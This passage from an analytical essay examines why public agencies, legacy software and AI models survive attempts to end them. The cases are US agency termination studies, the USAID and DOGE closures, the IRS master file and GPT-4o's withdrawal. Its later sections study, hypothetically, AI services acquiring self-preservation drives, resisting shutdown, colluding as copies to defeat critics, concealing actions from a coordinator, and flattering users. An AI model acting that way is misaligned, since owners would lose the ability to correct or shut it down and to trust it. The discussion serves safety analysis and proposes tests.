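In the best-known count of surviving agencies, published in a 1976 book, the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of the 175 federal agencies that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. Lewis seemed to find the opposite, because 251 of the 426 agencies that the government created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by the close of 1997. Lewis gives this share as 62 percent, but the counts work out to 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

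Kaufman's agencies closed at a rate of about a third of 1 percent a year. Lewis's closed at about 3.8 percent a year, based on 251 closures in 6,550 yearly observations of agencies. At Lewis's rate, only about 14 percent of a group of agencies would last 50 years, whereas about 85 percent of Kaufman's did.

Much of the difference comes from how the two researchers chose their agencies. Kaufman's 1923 group included only agencies that had survived until that year. His count leaves out any agency that opened in 1910 and closed in 1915, or opened in 1930 and closed in 1940. Lewis followed agencies from their creation, so his count includes short-lived ones. Kaufman also looked only at agencies inside the executive departments, which may be safer than independent ones. Boin and colleagues quote his admission that his selection was biased "heavily in favor of continuity".

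Kaufman and Lewis also defined the end of an agency differently. According to *Do Adaptation and Selection Affect the Survival of Public Organizations?*, by Kuipers, van Witteloostuijn and colleagues, Kaufman counted an agency as ended only when the boundary around its group of people had disappeared. Lewis also counted an agency as ended if it changed its name, location and functions, even if most of its staff carried on. For example, when Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, a new board in the Department of Transportation took over its remaining work.

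The definition of termination affects what we can infer about motives from the counts. Congress closed the Bureau of Mines in 1995, and more than 1,200 people lost their jobs within three months. The National Biological Service lost its independence around the same time, but most of its staff moved to the US Geological Survey. Lewis counts both as terminations. An employee who expects to keep the same work and salary under another name has much less reason to resist, so a high closure rate by Lewis's definition doesn't mean that officials are bad at defending their jobs. Neither researcher measured what agencies did to stay open.

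### Politics, age and money

The risk of closure in Lewis's data depended heavily on which party held power. It was about 67 percent higher when the president was from a different party than the one in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party controlled both the presidency and Congress. The risk was greatest for agencies created while one party controlled both, once the other party had gained control of both. Agencies created by law were about half as likely to close as those created by executive action.

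A public body can be closed without a change of the party in power, as many New Deal bodies were. Of the 63, only 16 were left by 2007, including the Tennessee Valley Authority, and about half had lasted no more than 12 years. Democrats controlled the presidency and Congress during 83 percent of the closures. Many of the bodies dealt with an economic emergency, so the party that had created them could close them without giving up anything it still wanted.

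An agency's age also affects its risk of being closed. In the 1960s Anthony Downs, whose work on officials' motives preceded Niskanen's, argued that older bureaus are less likely to die because they have had time to win supporters. If so, the risk should be highest at the start and fall steadily. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, expected it to rise before falling. Politicians who create an agency don't know whether it will be competent or follow their wishes, and they learn mainly from rare, serious failures. Several accidents in five years are stronger evidence against an agency than one in its first year, which may be bad luck. Closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to reverse, so politicians have good reason to wait until they know more.

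Using Lewis's data, Carpenter and Lewis found that the risk of closure started low, peaked at around five years and then declined. The odds were about twice as high in the fifth year as in the first. That difference is barely significant at the 10 percent level, a weak standard, but the evidence against Downs's pattern is stronger in models that fit a smooth curve through all the years. Agencies were also less likely to close when the federal deficit was large. Closing an agency can cost more than it saves at first, because of severance pay, canceled contracts and replacement arrangements, even though politicians often justify closures as a way to save money.

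Britain is a useful comparison because a government with a parliamentary majority can usually close a public body without the agreement of a separately elected president. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, studied 723 British bodies that worked at some distance from ministers between 1985 and 2008. A change of governing party had no effect on the risk of closure, although Lewis's American findings on party conflict would suggest that a new party closes many of its opponents' creations. Heavily indebted governments closed more bodies, which is hard to reconcile with the American finding on deficits. Regulators lasted longer than other bodies, perhaps because abolishing them would have made investors stop trusting the government's promises.

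Individual ministers seem to matter more than parties. James, Petrovsky and colleagues (2015), in *The Politics of Agency Death*, found that ministers tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially when the press was paying attention. Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to close, and the replacements did no better than the agencies they replaced. Agencies that relied less on the government's annual budget were somewhat safer, as the tea board did after the industry began paying its experts.

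These findings suggest that the agencies' own actions contributed only modestly to their survival. A law, a source of fees or a sympathetic president can protect an agency whose staff never lobby anyone. But an agency may have lobbied for its law or fees, and the statistics can't separate that lobbying from good luck at its creation.

### USAID and DOGE

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) was far larger than the tea board, managing more than $35 billion in grants and aid programs in fiscal 2024. Democrats controlled the presidency and Congress when it was created in 1961, and Republicans controlled both in 2025. That is the riskiest combination in Lewis's analysis, but USAID had survived it in 2017 and 2018, so party control alone can't explain what happened next.

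On January 20, 2025, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid. On March 10, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the cancellation of 83 percent of USAID's programs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Agency for International Development*. The State Department would take over the rest.

The main resistance to closing USAID came through the courts. Nonprofit groups and businesses with canceled contracts sued, and a judge ruled that Congress, not the president, had the power to decide whether to spend foreign aid. The judge ordered the government to pay what it already owed but left decisions about individual contracts to the administration (Dumas Clarion). In a separate case, an appeals court lifted a block on dismantling the agency, and the State Department then announced the closure (Straight Arrow News, *State Department formally dismantles USAID after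 court overturns block*). In July, a judge dismissed further suits against the closure (Miolene, 2025, *Judge dismisses lawsuits challenging Trump's USAID dismantling*).

USAID's own leadership was helping to close the agency. It joined the State Department in notifying Congress of the planned reorganization, Good Morning America reported. The heads of the Legal Services Corporation, by contrast, had organized its defense in 1980. Thousands of USAID employees had salaries at stake but could do little without control of the agency's money, contracts or communications.

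USAID's fate also shows that dependence protects a public body only if the people who rely on it have some influence over its sponsor. Many people relied on USAID for food and medicine, but they lived abroad and could not vote in American elections. Tea importers were far fewer and needed their board far less, but they could influence Congress, which controlled it.

High closing costs didn't save the agency either. An official leading the shutdown estimated that settling its existing contracts would cost nearly $6 billion, about three times its yearly operating budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *USAID Shutdown Costs Top $6 Billion, Internal Estimate Shows*. By Carpenter and Lewis's reasoning, this cost and the large federal deficit at the time should both have discouraged closure, so the administration must have had strong reasons to want the agency gone.

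Some of USAID's work survived the agency's closure. The State Department OIG's *Evaluation of Department of State Administration of Foreign Assistance Programs* (2026) found that in September 2025, 17 State Department bureaus and offices were running 1,504 former USAID programs and related awards worth $51.5 billion. The department had inherited commitments that someone had to manage, whether or not USAID staff came with them. In June 2026, Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who called the closure illegal, was still asking the department about unsettled awards and 31 properties it had not disposed of.

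The official leading the USAID shutdown came from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which had ended by November 2025. President Trump had created DOGE by executive order on his first day in office to cut government spending, and it was due to end on July 4, 2026. When asked about DOGE early that November, Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director, replied, "That doesn't exist." Reuters' *Exclusive-DOGE 'doesn't exist' with eight months left on its charter* (2025) reported that critics thought DOGE had produced few measurable savings.

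Nobody at DOGE seems to have fought publicly to keep it open. Fortune (2025) reported that its top officials had moved to other federal offices, so they could keep government positions after it closed. This fits the self-interest explanation. At first sight, it fits the assigned-goal explanation less well, because there is always more government spending to cut, and staff who cared only about that task might have asked for an extension.

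In December, two federal employees told Fortune (2025) that DOGE's work was continuing. If its former officials could cut spending just as well from other offices, even those devoted to cutting costs had no reason to defend DOGE. Its end therefore doesn't tell us whether they cared more about their careers or their mission, since they may not have needed DOGE for either by then.

DOGE was also easy to close. It was temporary, and the president had created it by executive order in January, so he could end it without asking Congress. The administration did so in November, before DOGE's expiry date.

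### Selection without a motive

In each of these closures, a sponsor chose to act, but the bodies that survive can still give a misleading impression of how organizations behave. The economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that firms which happen to make profits survive even if their owners don't know why they succeed. An economist who sees only the survivors may conclude that they all aimed at profit, when some were lucky.

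The same argument works for protection against closure. Suppose a government has 1,000 public bodies. Half have no particular protection and face a 10 percent risk of closure every year. The other half happen to have routines that make them awkward to close, such as collecting fees or automatically renewing their charters, and face a risk of 2 percent. No body ever changes its behavior, and the government creates no new ones. After 20 years, the numbers left are

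500 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 61 unprotected bodies

500 × 0.98²⁰ ≈ 334 protected bodies

About 85 percent of the survivors are now protected, compared with 50 percent at the start.

| Years passed | Unprotected | Protected | Protected share | Average risk in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 174 | 409 | 70% | 4.4% |
| 20 | 61 | 334 | 85% | 3.2% |
| 40 | 7 | 223 | 97% | 2.3% |

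By year 20 the average risk of closure has fallen by almost half, much as Downs would have predicted, but entirely because unprotected bodies have closed. Each remaining body is exactly as easy to close as it was on its first day. An observer who arrived at that point might wrongly conclude that public bodies learn to defend themselves as they age. This process can't produce the early rise in risk that Carpenter and Lewis found, because it only ever lowers the average. Something else, such as politicians' learning, has to explain the first five years.

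The example also makes Kaufman's result less surprising. If the government creates 60 bodies every year, half of each kind, it will eventually have 300 unprotected bodies and 1,500 protected ones. About 30 percent of all the bodies in existence on a given day will still exist 50 years later, but only about 18 percent of the 60 created that year will last as long. A researcher who starts with existing bodies, as Kaufman did, will therefore find more durability than one who starts with new ones. The gap in this invented example is much smaller than the real gap between Kaufman's and Lewis's results, so their different definitions and types of agency probably mattered too.

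In articles from 1977 and 1984, the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman based a general theory of organizations on selection. As Kuipers and colleagues summarize it, organizations struggle to change their core, and their surroundings usually change faster than they do. Customers and politicians also want an organization to be reliable and accountable, so one that keeps reinventing itself loses their trust. Organizations that hardly change are therefore more likely to survive than those that keep adapting. New kinds of organization spread mainly because new bodies replace old ones rather than because old ones transform.

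If Hannan and Freeman are right, a bureau that seems to defend its old ways stubbornly may simply be one that its sponsors kept because it was reliable. Kuipers and colleagues tested the theory on 142 independent US agencies. Major changes in an agency's goals did not significantly affect its survival, but selection did seem to matter, especially in an agency's adolescence. This is some support for selection, but not for the idea that selection favors self-protection, because the researchers didn't compare agencies that resisted closure with those that accepted it.

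Selection doesn't create protective routines, though. The number of protected bodies also falls, from 500 to 334, and would grow only if new bodies copied the survivors, perhaps by adopting a charter like that of an agency that has lasted.

Selection could work on AI services as well as on bureaus, but it can't explain why a body starts doing something new when threatened, as the Legal Services Corporation did in 1980. To tell selection from deliberate resistance, we would need to follow the same bodies before and after someone proposed to close them. Selection would be enough to explain the survival of bodies that had been doing the same things all along, but not a body that started writing to legislators the week after the proposal, because someone or something inside it must have noticed the threat.

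## The US tax master file and GPT-4o: software that is hard to retire

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has spent many years trying to replace the Individual Master File, a set of programs from the 1960s, and still runs it every night. The programs can't recognize a threat or lobby against it, and they have no salary or goal of their own to protect, so self-interest on their part can't explain why they have lasted. But the people around them have interests, as do the people who defended GPT-4o, a chatbot model that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 and brought back almost at once.

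### What depends on the master file

The master file holds individuals' tax accounts. According to an IRS privacy assessment (2026), it is a collection of programs that post returns, payments and corrections in nightly batches and then send out data for refunds and notices. Staff see the results only through other systems. More than 20 IRS systems exchange data with the file, as do the Census Bureau and the Social Security Administration. GAO's *IRS Is Developing a New Modernization Framework* (2025) found that virtually all IRS applications depend directly or indirectly on the file's output.

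An early replacement project moved only some of the simpler returns to a new system before the IRS changed its approach. The current effort began in 2009. According to GAO, the IRS changed its plans several times, and one major milestone slipped from 2014 to 2023. By January 2023 the agency had suspended two programs essential to the replacement. It later resumed the work and aimed to finish in fiscal 2028, but in March 2025 it paused all its modernization programs to reconsider its priorities.

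By September 2024 the replacement had cost $2 billion. The cost of keeping the old system is harder to establish, because the IRS did not know the total cost of its aging technology, according to Nextgov's *IRS not capturing the true cost of its legacy IT footprint* (2023).

### Matching the old system's output

In 2016 the IRS began rewriting the master file's two most complex programs from assembly language, an old and very detailed way of writing code, into the modern language Java. *The Individual Tax Processing Engine Project Is Progressing, but Risks Remain* (2024), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, explains why this was slow. The new engine had to produce the same output as the old programs, so testers ran both and investigated every mismatch. Some mismatches were errors in the new code. Others came from inconsistencies in the old file, such as odd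 data formats, that had never caused trouble in daily use but that the engineers now had to account for.

The IRS originally required 38 processing cycles without a defect before it would run the two systems side by side. The project couldn't meet that condition by April 2024, so the chief information officer let the side-by-side runs begin while engineers were still fixing defects. Managers then marked the risk of delay as closed, which removed it from the quarterly reports that informed Congress. They said they closed it because they had a plan to deal with the problem, but TIGTA thought it should have stayed open.

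The new engine was due to take over in January 2025, but the IRS decided to wait until after that year's filing season. The delay could cost up to $70 million, according to Government Executive's *IRS delay on key system could cost up to $70 million* (2024). The IRS's *Capital Investment Plan* reports that the engine has run reliably in production since mid-2025, and that the IRS is still moving other parts of the master file to Java.

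The IRS is therefore replacing the master file piece by piece. Each new piece has to match the old output, so the other systems don't need to change. But this also preserves the old formats, which could remain in use after all the original code is gone.

A failed switch in filing season could end an official's career, but it could also delay refunds for millions of people. The risk to refunds gave officials good reason to wait, so their caution can be explained without self-interest.

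The president of the union that represents IRS employees criticized the old system rather than defending it, complaining that the agency's technology was older than many chief executives' parents, the Press Herald reported. The union may have had its own reason to complain, since modernization brings the agency money. By 2026 the incentives had changed, because the IRS planned to use new technology to make up for further staff cuts. In Government Executive's *IRS lacks transparent plans to leverage tech* (2026), two IT employees said this would not work any time soon. Their jobs were at stake, but GAO, which had no such stake, was still waiting for details of the new plan more than a year after the pause.

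The IRS has closed newer software much more easily. Direct File, which let some taxpayers file online for free, opened in 2024, and the Trump administration shut it down soon afterwards. Its users could file in other ways, but the IRS would have no other complete record of individual accounts if the master file stopped.

### Lock-in

In a 1989 article, the economist W. Brian Arthur modeled how a technology can become hard to displace because others have already adopted it. Suppose users arrive one at a time and choose between systems A and B. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, and each user's preference is worth 5 to that user. Each system also becomes more useful as more people adopt it, by 0.5 for every earlier user. Someone who prefers B will still choose A when

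0.5 × (A's users − B's users) > 5

which means when A's lead is above 10. Until then, everyone chooses the system they prefer, and the lead goes up or down by one like a series of coin tosses. Sooner or later one system gets 11 users ahead, on average after 121 people have chosen. From then on everyone picks the leader, including the half who would have preferred the other system. Arthur called this lock-in.

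A head start can matter more than quality. When 60 percent of users prefer system B to system A, A wins about 1 percent of the time if both start with no users, but two thirds of the time if it starts 10 users ahead.

The master file could last without anyone wanting it to. It is used mostly by other programs, and once many IRS systems could read its formats, it made sense to write the next system to use them too, even if a programmer starting afresh would have chosen something better.

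The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In 1985 the economic historian Paul David argued that typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. He cited US Navy tests from the 1940s in which August Dvorak's rival layout was so much faster that it repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this in 1990. They found that the Navy tests were badly controlled and that Dvorak may have been involved in them. A more careful government test in 1956 found no advantage in retraining. They also argued that if a rival technology is much better, its owner can make money by helping people switch, for example by paying for their training. An old standard may therefore survive because replacing it would cost more than the improvement is worth.

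Their objection has some force for the master file. Typists and offices choose separately, but the IRS owns nearly all the programs involved and can change them together. The computers that run its systems also went through three filing seasons in a row without an outage, so delay caused few visible problems. But waiting is becoming riskier, because fewer new staff know the old programming languages and many who do are old enough to retire. The IRS also changed its plans repeatedly, which is hard to describe as a careful decision to keep a system that works. Lock-in probably explains why replacement was expensive, and unstable plans and funding explain some of the delay.

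### The return of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was hard to retire because its users wanted to keep it. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older model from ChatGPT. It reversed the decision within 24 hours, after many requests from paying customers, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as brainstorming to a new model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style.

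OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT again on February 13, 2026, and this time did not restore it. It said that newer models offered more warmth and more control over style, and that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure probably understates users' attachment to the model. It had come back only for paying subscribers, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes, so most users may not have been able to choose it. Even 0.1 percent of hundreds of millions of users could be hundreds of thousands of people.

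Many GPT-4o users were angry again, TechRadar reported. Some began building their own versions, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Software developers kept their access for a while through OpenAI's programming interface, as the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms.

This sequence fits the dependence explanation well. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back when many paying customers relied on it and had no substitute they liked, and retired it when fewer did. Arthur's model fits less well, because one person's use of GPT-4o does little to make it more useful to someone else. That may help explain why OpenAI needed only six months to retire it. Each user could switch separately, whereas the IRS had to keep hundreds of connected programs working at once.

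Only the people involved acted out of self-interest. Users wanted to keep something they enjoyed, and OpenAI wanted their subscriptions. As resource dependence theory would predict, the company gave in to people whose money it needed. It might have restored the model even without human managers, since a pricing service instructed to maximize revenue would also have had reason to do so.

### Training for approval

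GPT-4o may have had so many defenders because of how OpenAI trained it. Developers commonly adjust a chatbot using people's ratings of its replies. If people give higher ratings to warm replies that agree with them, training makes such replies more common. Users may then grow attached to the model and object when the company withdraws it. In that case, the training would have given the model protection that neither it nor its developers sought.

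There is good evidence that training on ratings can make a model flatter people. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. But the withdrawal came more than three months before the protests, so that update was not the version people were defending.

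It is less clear that flattery caused the attachment. The Decoder describes the model's style as people-pleasing and says that some users had grown attached to it. But people also get used to a tool and resent losing it without warning, as office workers do when someone redesigns their software. To separate the two causes, a company could randomly assign new users to one of two versions of a model, only one of them trained on users' ratings, and withdraw both after six months. If users of the version trained on ratings protested much more, the training would be at least part of the cause.

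OpenAI also passed on some of what people had liked about GPT-4o, saying that feedback about it had directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The selection explanation requires this kind of copying, and OpenAI did it deliberately, for an ordinary commercial reason. If companies keep the traits that customers protest about losing, later models could become steadily harder to withdraw, even if no model acts to prevent its own retirement. Drexler's remark that software avoids being scrapped by being valuable is reassuring only if what users defend is also good for them.

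Users' attachment could explain the protests even if GPT-4o did not encourage them. Researchers could test whether a model encourages protests by telling it, in half of a set of conversations, that its developer plans to retire it. If more of its replies in that half encouraged users to object, attachment would no longer be a sufficient explanation.

### Rebuilding old software with AI

Replacing old code takes much less work than it used to. Koebler (2026), in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*, reports on hobbyists who decompile video games, recreating a game's source code from the finished program. A moderately sized game used to take a group of volunteers years. By October 2026, AI models had made the work so easy that decomp.dev, a site that tracked the volunteers' progress, announced it was closing. In the same weeks, people released AI-written copies of Adobe's and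 Microsoft's office and design software that mostly worked. McClure (2026), in *The game reverse engineering community is the latest casualty of AI*, reports that other groups of hobbyists have given up too.

Decompiling games suits AI partly because a program can check the result. In the strictest kind of decompilation, the new source code must compile to exactly the same program as the original. The IRS similarly checks its new code by comparing its output with that of the old code, and it has the advantage of still having the old source code. It has already used AI tools to improve some of the Java code that replaced parts of the master file. In April 2026 an IRS employee told Government Executive that the staff didn't yet have the right tools to convert old systems quickly. That was six months before Koebler's report, and the models have improved a great deal since.

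Writing the code is only part of the cost, however. Let V be the value of replacing an old system, R the cost of rewriting it, n the number of connected programs, k the cost of adapting each one, and T the cost of testing the new system and running it beside the old one. Replacement is worthwhile when

V > R + nk + T

Suppose V is 500, R is 200, T is 150, and each of 300 connected programs has an adaptation cost k of 1. The total cost is 650, which is more than V, so the old system stays. If AI cuts R and k by 80 percent, the total falls to 250 and replacement is worthwhile. But if T is 450, the same cut lowers the total only from 950 to 550, which is still more than V, so the old system stays.

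For the master file, T is probably large. Unlike a game that fans rebuild, tax law keeps changing during the work, and the IRS has to keep processing returns throughout. The IRS also can't fully test a new system until that system has been through a filing season. AI can help with testing too, but someone still has to decide when the evidence is good enough to trust the new system with taxpayers' refunds. Cheaper code should therefore weaken lock-in most where mistakes are easy to find and do little harm.

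### Depending on AI systems

AI makes old software easier to replace, but agencies are also starting to rely on AI. The IRS cut more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025, and its chief is now promoting an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). The agency has hundreds of uses for AI and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them (Cohn, 2026, *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*).

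The IRS's dependence on AI comes less from the number of uses than from the loss of people who could do the work without it. If clerks could sort letters almost as quickly as an AI tool does, the agency can easily drop the tool. *IRS workforce issues prominent among watchdog's FY27 priorities* (Heckman, 2026) reports that the inspector general found that the staff cuts happened quickly and that many experienced employees left. FedScoop reports that staff shortages and late technology increased the backlog in the 2026 filing season, so the new systems had not fully made up for the missing people.

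If those systems do fill the gap, the IRS may find them hard to give up, but for a different reason than with the master file. AI could rewrite their code cheaply, but hiring and training people who can judge a difficult tax case on their own would take years. The companies that sell the systems would have an interest in keeping the contracts, and managers who had promised savings would have an interest in not admitting a mistake, but returning to human staff would be slow even without those interests.

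An agency could measure this kind of dependence before it becomes serious by switching off one AI system for a week outside filing season and recording how much of the work its staff still complete. When ClueBot NG broke down, Wikipedia's editors still got the work done, but more slowly. If the agency's staff could not do the work at all, it would need a trained reserve or a second supplier before it could safely retire the system.

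## Drexler's comprehensive AI services: can a pool of bounded services acquire drives?

The IRS master file has outlasted several plans to replace it, though no part of it aims to last. Drexler similarly expected that a large pool of AI services would tend to keep going and gain resources, as an economy does, even if no single service aimed to do either. Critics reply that such a pool could start to act like one agent, or that someone would direct it toward a single open-ended goal.

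### Why a bounded task gives no reason to survive

Drexler's argument starts from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom used the thesis to warn that a highly intelligent machine might have a terrible goal, but Drexler pointed out that it equally allows the machine's goal to be a small task that ends.

A narrow task can still use vast resources. Around 1990 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked to Drexler that a machine trying to play the best possible chess could use everything within reach by turning it into chess-playing machinery. But a system translating one sentence has no use for such resources, even if it is very intelligent. Developers who train for speed and low cost will tend to remove any effort the system makes to secure its own future, because that effort wastes computing time.

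Drexler thought management could work the same way. Running a pool of services involves finding out what users want, choosing services, supplying computing power, checking quality and installing upgrades. Each of these can be a separate job with a budget and a deadline. Improving a translator is also a separate job from translating, so the translator doesn't have to improve itself.

This is probably the weakest step in the argument. "Supply computing power for this job" is a task that ends, but customers usually want "keep this service available", which has no end and makes the service's own survival its assigned task.

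The coordinating service may be hard to limit too. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo (2019) accepted that many services could be short-sighted, but doubted that the one allocating work among all the others could be, since it would have to carry out long plans. Drexler could answer that several bounded services would share the coordinating. Ngo thought the disagreement would then be about whether a divided coordinator could compete with a unified one. He thought many complex tasks don't divide easily, such as writing about Drexler's ideas, which required keeping an overall impression of them in mind.

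Competition could also remove the people who set the limits. If a chief executive can no longer improve on an AI system's strategic advice, the company has little reason to keep a chief executive. The services might then all follow one instruction, such as maximizing shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agreed this would be dangerous. The drive would then come from a goal that people had assigned, as the assigned-goal explanation predicts, rather than from the services themselves.

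### A pool without a single goal

Drexler also argued that a group of rational services need not behave like one rational agent. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximizing the expected value of some "utility function", which assigns a number to every outcome. A single service can easily meet this standard. If it acts only once, for example, it cannot make inconsistent choices.

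A pool of services can have inconsistent preferences even if each service's own preferences are consistent. Suppose three services vote on what the pool should improve next. The first ranks speed first, then accuracy, then security. The second ranks accuracy first, then security, then speed, and the third ranks security first, then speed, then accuracy. Two of the three prefer speed to accuracy, two prefer accuracy to security, and two prefer security to speed. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no utility function can represent them.

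A client can also use one service to criticize another's plan. Drexler considered this a basic difference between a pool and a single agent.

But a group can lack a single goal and still press for money. All three services in the example could support a larger budget, because it would help with any of the improvements. Members with different aims are most likely to agree on instrumental goals, just as legal aid's employees and clients could defend the same budget for different reasons. The lack of a shared utility function is therefore weak protection against a drive. A stronger protection is that a service whose task ends today has no use for next year's budget.

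### Tropisms

In biology, a tropism is an automatic response such as a plant's growth toward light. Drexler uses the word for tendencies toward survival and resources that arise in a system from the separate incentives of its parts. For example, useful software stays in use, security services protect other software from tampering, research services improve AI, and services gain resources by selling something of value or sometimes by fraud.

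The global economy already does all of this. Drexler thought it can be useful to speak of an economy's will, but that this doesn't give the economy the properties of an agent with a will. Arguing that a diffuse system would turn itself into such an agent to survive is also circular, because the system would already have to be one to make that plan.

However, a system can be hard to shut down even if it has no will. Suppose an automated office has a monitoring service that restarts any program that stops and a security service that reverses unapproved changes. If an official tries to close the office by switching off its programs one at a time, the programs will be running again a minute later. The official can still close it by first changing the list of approved programs. Drexler notes that security services allow upgrades and replacement, so this kind of tropism should resist accidents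 and intruders but not the owner.

The dependence explanation applies here too, because an owner may have the authority to close a system but be unable to manage without it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that delegating work to AI can reduce people's influence if they become more dependent on it and lose practical ways to challenge or replace it.

How a service is built also matters. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines a machine that tidies a house by following a huge number of if-then rules. It reliably produces a tidy house but never looks for new ways to do so, and nothing pushes it to become a more consistent agent. A monitoring service built like this would stop restarting programs once the official removed its permission. A service that can reason and is told to keep the office running might look for another way. Many AI services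 today are general-purpose models with narrow instructions, so they may be able to find one even if their task is simple.

Drexler left the question open. There is no sharp line between agents and other systems, and Drexler warned that connected services might develop unintended and risky behavior like that of an agent. Drexler called for research on how to design reliable pools of services and on what such emergent agents would be like.

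### Services that rely on one another

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, call this possibility emergent agency, in which a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has. We can predict a termite colony's behavior well by supposing that it is trying to build a mound, though no single termite can build one or seems to be trying to. Similarly, in machine learning, a component that chooses actions without looking ahead and another that only scores them can together learn to plan far ahead.

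Hammond and colleagues describe moderation programs on a social network as a possible example of an emergent goal. Each program only tries to increase activity or filter out content that users dislike, but together they might steadily shift users' political views. Hammond and colleagues also suggest that agents working on a task could come to rely on one another, which would make self-preservation useful to the group even if no single agent seeks it.

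They don't work out how this would happen, but bounded tasks alone could produce a version of it. Suppose every service needs the shared pool to finish its job, each job takes 10 minutes, and an average of 60 jobs start every hour at random times. The average number of jobs in progress is

60 × 10/60 = 10

and the chance that none is in progress at a given moment is

e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.000045

or about 1 in 22,000. If someone shut the pool down without warning, about ten services would usually fail at their tasks. By the inequality p − q > c, each of them has a reason to prevent the shutdown if that costs it little. No service has this reason for more than 10 minutes, but at almost any moment some service in the pool does.

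The services would also need information about the shutdown and a way to prevent it. Even then, the owner could stop accepting new jobs and wait 10 minutes, after which no service would have an unfinished task to protect. This would fail if some service had the standing job of finding new work, or if jobs kept creating further jobs. The owner could check for this by emptying the pool once a month and investigating if new jobs kept appearing.

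Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of emergence speculative, and in February 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents. Simple robots modeled on termites had built large structures without central coordination, but their designers had intended them to build things.

### General ability from limited parts

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a network of more limited agents. They call this "patchwork AGI". In their example, a coordinating agent that has to produce a financial report asks a second agent to find news and company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyze the trends, then writes the summary. No single agent could have done the whole job. Tomašev and colleagues expect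 cost to encourage such arrangements, because a cheap specialist is good enough for most tasks.

This supports Drexler's claim that general ability doesn't require one general agent. General ability also doesn't imply a drive, since the four agents can finish the report and stop. But Tomašev and colleagues add that groups of agents may come to resemble corporations, with goals distinct from their members', and that people might not notice at once when a network became generally capable. They suggest watching for signs such as a stable cluster of agents that exchange a lot of information. Such a cluster would also be a useful warning about drives, because a group that stays together after finishing its task is no longer limited in duration.

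The coordinator could undo much of the benefit of limiting the other agents. In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues favor systems of deliberately limited agents but accept that a coordinator with access to all information and tools would bring back the risks of a single powerful agent. They propose several coordinators with narrow powers that check one another and refer critical decisions to people. They acknowledge that one agent may do better when a task depends on keeping the whole context together, so companies will sometimes have a reason not to divide the work.

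Even an unrestricted coordinator would not have all the information its services have. Rauba and colleagues expect this gap, which is usual between a principal and an agent, because reading everything the services had read would defeat the purpose of delegating. A service whose aim differed from the coordinator's could exploit the gap by concealing what it does (hidden action) or by appearing trustworthy until it had more freedom (hidden information).

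Rauba and colleagues recommend two remedies from economics: limiting what the agents can do, and rewarding them for doing what the principal wants. Limits should work on any service, but rewards, like Niskanen's salary cuts, would not influence a service that has no use for them. Rauba and colleagues argue that models of self-interested choice may fit AI agents better than people, because developers train the agents to optimize an objective. Drexler objects to this kind of reasoning because rewards shape a system during training, but the finished system need not seek them.

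### Copies of one design

Drexler thought it would be easy to stop services from conspiring. Developers can use many services with different training, information and roles, erase their memory between tasks, and have critics examine each answer. A single critic can then defeat a conspiracy by reporting a problem.

This depends on the critics being different. Tomašev and colleagues point out that agents may be copies of one model, which would help them coordinate. Suppose each of 20 critics has a 50 percent chance of letting a deceptive plan through. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all 20 let it through is

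0.5²⁰ ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million. If they are copies that always make the same decision, the chance is one in two, no better than with a single critic. A company that used one model for every role to save money would lose most of the protection.

Copying also strengthens selection. A developer can copy a successful service thousands of times, whereas nothing copied the well-protected public bodies in the earlier calculation, so they never grew in number. Drexler accepted that evolutionary pressure can produce powerful agents from simpler systems, and Hammond and colleagues warn that competition can give AI agents undesirable tendencies.

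Whether the pool acquires drives depends on which services developers copy. If they keep those that finish tasks quickly and cheaply, self-protection should become rarer because it wastes resources. If they keep the ones customers most object to losing, they face the problem already seen with GPT-4o. Drexler had a similar worry, that AI services could become very good at pleasing people they harm.

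### When a group has aims of its own

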